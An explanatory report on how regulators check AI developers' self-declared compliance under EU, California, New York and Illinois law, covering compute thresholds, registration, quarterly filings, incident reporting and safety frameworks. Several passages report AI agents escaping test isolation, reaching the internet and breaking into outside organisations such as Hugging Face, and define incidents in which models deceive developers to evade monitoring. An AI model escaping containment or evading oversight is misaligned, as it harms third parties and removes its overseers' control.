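# Self-Declared Compliance by AI Developers and How Regulators Check It

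## What self-declared compliance is and why regulators rely on it

Self-declared compliance is an organisation's own statement that it meets a rule, made without prior approval or outside proof. Tax returns work this way, and self-declaration has become the normal method in laws on advanced AI. The European Union and California already require developers of the largest AI models to describe in writing how they manage risks, publish much of that writing and send the rest to a government office. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Illinois will require a basic filing on ownership and contacts from that date, and the written account of risk management from 1 January 2028.

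Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier model. A company that trains one is a large frontier developer if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework, its own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, it must also publish a transparency report, which most companies call a system card or model card, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, including models it never releases. The statute does not provide for officials to visit the company to run the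 model or read the test logs. Lawyers would call SB 53 one of several disclosure directives, which are legal rules or orders that make an organisation publish or file information about its AI work.

### Three questions about a declaration

An official who receives a declaration of compliance can ask whether the company made it, whether it is true, and whether it covers what matters. One answer does not determine the others, and some take much more work to find.

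Checking whether a company made its declaration is mostly clerical work. Someone compares a list of companies with an inbox and a set of websites. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, did this in its first month with enforcement powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office wrote in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of training data required by law.

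Regulators need to know which companies the state laws cover, but coverage depends on how much computing power a company used for training, and companies seldom publish that figure. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it, counted three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded from that count that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also names Google and Anthropic. METR's list is more plausible, since the law also covers a company that has only begun a training run of that size. The two lists differ because the companies' own figures aren't public.

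The hardest thing to check is whether a developer's statements are true. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before release, then states in its transparency report that it did so. The report would read the same if the developer had skipped half the tests. To find out, an outsider needs logs, internal messages or an employee willing to talk, plus the skill to interpret the evidence. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An investigator therefore has to establish both what happened and what the company could reasonably have believed.

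A company can also keep all its promises while leaving a danger out of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Developers set their own danger thresholds. The statute narrows the scope further by counting a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and by one of a few listed routes.

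Reporting rules differ on whether they cover theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents quickly, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights have gone to a foreign intelligence service can therefore truthfully say it has no such incident to report if nobody has been hurt yet. The EU's Code of Practice, as METR summarises it, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights. Checking the Californian developer's honesty would not close this gap, because the developer has not been dishonest.

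### Why lawmakers chose declarations

The first reason regulators rely on self-declared compliance is that developers have the information. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, much stricter California bill in 2024, he convened a working group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. The group wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", and it pointed to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The comparison supports a duty to disclose, but it gives less support to the idea that disclosure is enough, because a company prepared to conceal its research findings could also file a misleading summary of them.

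Agencies also have few people who could do the checking themselves. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article on the law and policy site Lawfare, cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Under the state laws, developers send filings to an emergency-management office in California, another in Illinois, and a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. None of these offices has an obvious source of staff who can judge a biological-weapons evaluation. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which could pay for some qualified staff.

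Private auditors are also in short supply. An early version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits. In an earlier paper on the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this duty would start only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a suitable one. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice for assessing compliance.

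Another argument for self-declared compliance is that companies can update their safety frameworks faster than legislators can update a statute. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, as CSIS recounts, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Any cyber tests written into the law in summer 2025 would probably have been the wrong ones by then. California's large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the legal definitions annually, starting by 1 January 2027. The drawback is that companies write the standards they are checked against. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the working groups behind the EU Code, has objected that companies should not "grade their own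 homework".

The last reason is political, and it probably mattered more than the others. Regulators were left with declarations after stronger proposals failed. In 2023 OpenAI itself argued for licensing, which would require a developer to get a government permit for a powerful model. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, stopped short of licensing but would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required outside auditors and the ability to shut a model down completely. In his veto message, Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only the most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which has a similar computing threshold plus a revenue test.

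Legislators also scaled back SB 53 in response to opposition. They dropped the audits, added the good-faith exception, and moved companies' assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential filings. New York scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as well. Legislators removed a clause from an early text that would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she negotiated brought the act into line with California's law.

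The federal government has been less consistent. President Trump's administration opposes state AI laws, and its executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. Yet on 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The models returned on 1 July, and by October writers at Lawfare were describing the overall arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The government has shown that it can stop a model, but it did so by an order under trade law, and the safety statutes still rely on developers' declarations.

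### From pledges to statutes

The statutes mostly turned companies' existing promises into legal duties. In 2023 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a UK summit on AI safety, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the computing threshold that most state bills still use. In May 2024 leading AI companies, eventually 20 of them, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they judged unacceptable. The EU enacted its AI Act the next month and left the detail for the largest models to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has not. When California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, they found that the major developers already had frameworks but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Hochul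 signed the RAISE Act that December and its amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models.

### The regimes compared

As of December 2026, five regimes account for most of the statements that AI developers owe to governments. METR's summary, updated on 28 July, compares the EU rules with the three state laws. Export controls are older and differ in that the seller needs a licence for certain goods and recipients, and the declaration is about the customer.

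| Regime | Who is covered | What is declared | To whom | Since when | Outside checking required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions both ways; lighter duties for other general-purpose models | That such a model is in development; safety framework; model report; serious incidents; training-data summary | AI Office; the training-data summary is public | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not under the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
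| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers; a shorter list for smaller frontier developers | Safety framework; transparency reports; internal-use summaries; critical safety incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, in more detail, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | No |
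| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General for incidents and audit reports | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 |
| US export controls | Exporters of controlled chips, software and technology | Who the recipient is and what the use will be | US Commerce Department | Older than the AI laws; extended to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 | No yearly audit; the department decides on licences |

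The EU rules have the widest scope. Their threshold is a tenth of the American one, the AI Office can add a smaller model or exempt a larger one, and the Code covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. Illinois is the exception in the last column. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, calls the Illinois law a step from transparency to verification. The audit will check a developer's declaration by testing whether it followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but will not assess whether the model is safe.

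### Models and companies, seldom research

A quantity of computing power, a company's revenue, a release or an incident triggers these duties. Almost none of these duties requires a scientist or a laboratory to certify a piece of research. The EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the European Commission states that research, development and prototyping before a release fall outside the Act. How far the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house is less settled. New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, giving a model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it,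 so it does not require a transparency report.

A university group could therefore discover a dangerous training method on a small model, never release the model, and owe no statement under any of the four AI laws. Large companies have a slightly broader duty, because the quarterly summary covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and a company's researchers are among the heaviest users of its unreleased models. But the company only has to describe risk from the model, and only if it has made an assessment to summarise, so it does not have to list its experiments or vouch for them.

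## Registration and periodic filings

Before filing anything, a developer decides for itself whether these laws apply to it, so coverage is also self-declared. Its staff estimate how much computing power went into a model and compare the figure with the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company files nothing, so the regulator has no statement to examine and may not know that the company made an estimate.

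### How developers count computing power

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers: how many chips the developer used, how many operations each chip can perform per second, the utilisation (the share of that peak speed the chips reach in practice) and the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 35% utilisation, runs of 90 and 30 days come to:

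- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations
- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 0.9 × 10^26 operations

The 90-day run makes the company a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, while the 30-day run falls just short of the threshold. On this hardware, the company would cross that threshold on day 34.

Invoices and logs will usually establish how many chips ran and for how long. Utilisation is less certain because it varies as chips fail and engineers restart the job, and somebody has to choose how to average it. At 39% utilisation instead of 35%, the 30-day run also passes 10^26 operations. The state laws count integer or floating-point operations without specifying a precision, and a modern chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that trains partly in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit speed in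 the formula may undercount.

A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the hardware. For a conventional model, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, the same as the 30-day run. An inspector with both sets of figures could check one against the other. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models describe both methods and accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure. The American statutes prescribe no method or margin of error. A 30% margin on the 30-day run would give a range of about 0.6 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which includes values on both sides of the American threshold.

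### What later training adds

Under the RAISE Act as the New York State Senate printed it, the count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Four more days of reinforcement learning on the whole cluster would push the 30-day model over the threshold. Developers now do a lot of this later training, often in a different team from the one that did the first run, so someone has to keep a running total.

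The New York wording also covers modifications a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a company that downloads another developer's very large model and fine-tunes it slightly takes on the original model's entire computing total. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, says only that fine-tuning needs "closer assessment". Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing power.

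The state definitions do not mention the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger "teacher" model whose answers train a smaller one. The EU AI Act's preamble counts the computing power used for synthetic data. Under the state definitions, a developer could release a strong small model trained this way and reasonably conclude that it is not a frontier model and needs no transparency report. Computing power is also a loose guide to ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

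New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If a 90-day run would pass the threshold and a 30-day run would not, a company that plans 90 days is covered from the first day, while one that plans 30 days is covered only once it decides to extend the run. Evidence of intent would be in budgets and planning documents, which no one has to file. National Law Review's guide advises developers to write a coverage memorandum recording their computing assumptions, group revenue, connections with New York and any exemption they rely on. This is good advice, and an investigator would be likely to ask for the memorandum, but it stays in the company's own files.

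The revenue test is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. However, a laboratory with billions in investment and almost no sales can train a model of any size and remain a smaller frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report, but it does not have to register, publish a safety framework or file quarterly summaries.

### The EU's notification

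The European threshold is 10^25 operations, which the cluster in the example would pass in just over three days. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. Almost a year later, it found three above the American threshold.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so they usually know in advance, and in its guidelines the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins. The developer may argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk (the Act's term for harm on a large scale) despite its size, but the Commission can reject those arguments.

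If a developer does not report a model, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. No American state official has a comparable power to designate a company. An attorney general who thought a developer had wrongly left itself out would have to sue, and would first have to establish how much computing power the developer had used.

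### Research exemptions

New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, California's act does not exempt academic institutions. The difference matters little at present, because a university would need something like the 100,000-chip cluster above for more than a month before California's law applied to it. The New York exemption does not cover a company's research division, however academic its work, or, as worded, a university in another state.

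The EU's exclusion for models used solely in scientific research could matter more, because companies can use it and the EU's threshold is lower. The developer judges whether its model qualifies and does not have to tell the AI Office that it is relying on the exclusion. If the company later turns the model into a product, the exclusion ends and the company must notify the AI Office. Outsiders will see the product but will struggle to establish when the model's purpose changed.

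### New York's disclosure statement

New York and Illinois will deal with part of this problem by making large developers register. The New York filing, a short document that the act calls a disclosure statement, must give the developer's name and any other names it trades under, its main address and all its offices in the state, its significant owners, and three named contacts who will answer officials' questions.

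A privately held developer, or one with a privately held ultimate parent, must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The beneficial owner is the real owner, even if the shares are registered in another name. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list includes only holders of 50% or more. A foreign state fund would therefore be listed if it held 6% of a private laboratory, but not if it held 40% of a publicly traded one. Stock exchange rules already make large holdings in listed companies public, which is presumably why legislators set the higher threshold.

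The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. Unlike a typical licensing authority, the office has no stated power to reject a complete statement or attach safety conditions to it. The fine specific to not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

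The act does not require registrants to list their models or the computing power used to develop them, so the office learns from a registration who a company is but little about why the law covers it. The office can fix this by asking every registrant for a computing estimate and the method used, because the act lets it prescribe the form, demand further information and make rules.

The office must also publish the names of the developers that have filed, which may be the most useful part of the scheme. Rivals, journalists and former employees will be able to look for missing names and ask why they are missing. A missing name could mean that a company is under the threshold, has no operations in New York or has ignored the law.

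New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to use it. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, and reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against those that don't. Two days after the launch, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal requires a login and that neither the law nor the announcement names any company the law covers.

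The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee in September, when Marc Gilman became deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, specialists from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and the governor promised more hires over the following months.

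### The quarterly summary of internal use

Developers register about every two years. The quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use is meant to keep regulators up to date.

Lawmakers had good reason to want filings that cover unreleased models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models inside the company than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No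 transparency report would have covered the research model, because OpenAI had not released it.

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model in February 2027 to write code and run experiments. Its published framework has to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer carries out the assessment its framework calls for and sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services and to DIGIT. New York guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, so a summary covering January to March would be due by 30 April.

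Neither law specifies what a quarterly summary must contain, whereas a critical safety incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. A one-paragraph summary stating that the company assessed its models and found the risk acceptable would seem to satisfy the wording of both statutes, though a determined regulator might not accept it.

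New York's office must restrict access to the summaries to authorised staff, and California's law limits it to those with a specific need to know. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislators probably copied the clause from California's law, where the cross-reference is correct. A court would most likely overlook the mistake, though a journalist's lawyer might argue that the exemption does not apply.

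New York's office may forward a summary to other government bodies, considering factors such as the severity of the risk and the need for coordination. It must consider sending summaries to the attorney general, whose new AI enforcement unit, announced on 17 November, will pursue breaches of the act. California's forwarding clause is narrower, covering incident reports and reports from employees but not the quarterly summaries. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would need no new legislation. An office such as Illinois's could then compare what a developer told each state, and differences between summaries of the same quarter would be an easy way to spot a possible error.

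Starting in 2028, New York's annual report will go to the governor and legislative leaders. WRFA describes the report as public. It must include anonymised totals for the incidents the office has reviewed. It does not have to mention the quarterly summaries unless the office decides that something in them is relevant to safety.

### Where the wording leaves room

The laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not directly require the developer to make an assessment every quarter. Neither statute expressly requires a company to file a statement saying that it made no assessment in a given quarter. An official who receives nothing for a quarter therefore can't tell whether the developer made no assessment, forgot to file or withheld a worrying result.

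The safety framework narrows this gap somewhat, because a large developer is legally required to follow its own framework. If the framework commits the company to assess internal use every three months, or before each new model goes into wide use inside the company, then skipping an assessment is unlawful even though the summary clause alone would allow it. But the company writes the framework, so it can choose less frequent assessments. It can also change an existing commitment later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

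Developers can also change the filing schedule. California's law lets a company replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing to the Office of Emergency Services, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In New York, the developer has to request the change and New York's office has to agree. New York officials can therefore refuse a proposal to file once a year, while California officials would have to argue that it was unreasonable.

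These gaps matter most for a careless or evasive developer. A conscientious one will probably assess its internal models often, because it needs the results for its own decisions. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could define the minimum contents of a summary and require a signed statement for quarters in which the developer assessed nothing. That would add almost no work for honest companies, and a developer that wanted to conceal an assessment would have to sign a false statement or obviously breach the filing requirement.

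### How quickly developers must report incidents

Incident reports don't follow a calendar. They fall due when something goes wrong, and the deadlines vary a good deal.

| Rules | Ordinary deadline | When the clock starts | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
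| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it did | 24 hours, on the same condition as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In both states, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority fits the emergency, such as the police. It does not replace the 72-hour report to the state, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes.

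When a reporting deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. California's statute does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to settle the definition themselves. A developer could investigate strange log entries for three weeks, conclude that they show an incident, and count its 15 days from then. New York's 72 hours begin once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer has to report while it is still investigating and can amend the report later. From January, companies that operate in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline, and California's office will hear of the same event later than New York's unless the developer chooses to report early.

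All of this applies only if the event is a critical safety incident, which is narrowly defined. California and New York use the same four categories. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

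The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so only the deception category could apply. The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because it was testing hacking ability, not deception. But it isn't clear that agents that find an unplanned way to talk to each other are deceiving their developer, or that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

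OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the law has a gap here. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Its own agents had done something close to this a few weeks earlier. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organisations. On 18 November a group of experts advising Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, along with much stronger measures such as emergency shutdown orders. These are recommendations, and the legal definition has not changed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which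 covered the proposals, refers to dozens of recent cases of models escaping from testing.

### What the filings have shown so far

A large developer that kept to the three-month schedule should have sent California three summaries by early December 2026. The summaries are confidential, and the state has not released how many it received or which companies filed. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting mechanism, and Mondaq directed companies to the contact details on its website in the meantime.

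California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due from 1 January 2027, will present anonymised, combined information. If only a few companies file, the state will have trouble saying much without identifying them. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced break-ins by their models. Readers could not tell from the total whether the companies had decided the events did not qualify or had failed to file required reports.

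### Two other designs

The US government nearly adopted a stricter version of the quarterly filing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The rule would have applied to any American company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months. It would also have covered owners of very large computing clusters, defined partly by a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example runs at exactly that speed, so adding one chip would have put it above the threshold. A cluster test is much harder to evade with optimistic estimates because it doesn't depend on utilisation or the number of training days.

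Companies would have notified the bureau of these activities each quarter, then had 30 days to answer the questions it sent back. The topics included training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests (attempts by testers to draw out dangerous behaviour) in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company that had reported once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

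This design would have closed two gaps in the state laws by letting the government choose the questions and by having companies file a signed statement even for quarters with nothing to report. Like the state laws, it provided for no inspectors, so the bureau would still have relied on the companies' answers. The bureau never issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had directed the department to collect the information. The federal scheme of June 2026 is voluntary.

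China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing before launch for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the developer assesses its own service and submits a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, together with material such as its blocked keywords and test questions. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

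The company therefore declares its own results, but unlike a Californian developer, it does not choose the test or the pass mark. Officials also test the models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that they put batches of questions to companies' systems before clearing them. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, which numbered 346 by the end of March 2025. A service that skips the filing risks being taken offline.

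The Chinese system checks more strictly whether a declaration is true, but it tests for different dangers. Much of the test concerns political content, along with discrimination and infringement of people's rights, and very little concerns weapons or loss of control. The interim measures also exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an unreleased research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face would not have needed a filing there.

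## Safety frameworks and the statement that they were followed

China's internet regulator sets the test that a developer's service must pass, whereas California and New York let developers choose their own tests and hold them to whatever they wrote in their safety frameworks. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks state law, even though the law itself doesn't specify that test.

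California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its act lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a separate violation. The act gives private parties no right to sue, so a former employee or a rival who knows of a breach has to persuade the attorney general to sue.

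### What a framework must cover

The act, as the New York State Senate printed it, requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations (safeguards that reduce the risk) in light of the results
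4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is large enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
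9. running internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

California's list has the same ten items as New York's, in the same order, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). In the sentence introducing the list, however, California asks how the developer "approaches" each item, while New York asks for detail on how it "handles" each one. New York officials will therefore have a better argument than California's against a framework that covers thresholds in two vague sentences.

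Because developers set their own standards, a company could write under the fifth heading that it uses outside evaluators when it considers them helpful, and then comply without ever hiring one.

In its transparency report, a smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. This is as close as either law comes to requiring a declaration of compliance. No executive has to certify that the company followed its framework, so a developer can list the steps it took and let readers assume the list is complete.

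The report is due by the time the model is released. Neither law sets a date for the company to state publicly whether it kept any promises in its framework about what it would do after release, such as watching for misuse.

### False statements and redactions

The ban on false statements about following a framework applies only to large developers, but both states also bar all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The good-faith exception protects an honest statement only if it was also reasonable.

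Suppose a company reports that it completed all its planned biological tests, but a contractor ran only half of them. If the company knew, it broke the law. If its safety team believed the contractor without opening the results, the statement was honest, but the attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable. If the contractor forged convincing results, the exception probably protects the company.

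The exception applies only to statements, however, and neither state makes one for the duty to comply with the framework. It should therefore be easier to prove that a company broke its framework than that it lied about following it, as long as the framework is precise enough to identify a violation. Even the company with the forged results did not run the tests it had promised, so the attorney general could still bring a case, though probably for a small penalty, because New York ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

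Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions. The rule does not cover material that was never in the document. A transparency report need only contain summaries, so a company can leave out an awkward detail without marking a redaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, summarizes an internal report on safeguards and omits details that OpenAI thought attackers might use.

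California's original bill would have made a false statement easier to prove. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of the bill, traces the act's final form to Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025. Besides adding the good-faith exception, legislators removed two kinds of evidence:

- Without yearly outside audits, the state has no regular record, written by someone other than the developer, of whether the company followed its framework. An auditor would also have found out which clauses were too vague to check before anyone argued about them.
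- Because assessments of internal use are now confidential, outside researchers cannot compare them with the published framework.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission can judge both a company's safety framework and whether the company followed it. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter, the only chapter xAI signed.

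A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The framework must define risk tiers, mostly by measurable capabilities, and the safeguards that go with them. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the model report, the company describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Both documents go to the AI Office, normally without redactions, while the public may get only a summary.

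The Code also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. The review covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. A company could still leave a breach out of its review, but this would create a false internal record that an employee or investigator might find. The American laws do not require developers to record their own breaches.

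The main benefit of signing the Code is that it gives providers a simpler way to show compliance with the AI Act, which lets them rely on the Code until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, and that it may consider their commitments when setting fines. Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing doesn't prove compliance, and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke its commitments.

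Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. Meta will probably have to account for each clause of the Code anyway, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

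### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was that capable, though the company's tests had not proved it.

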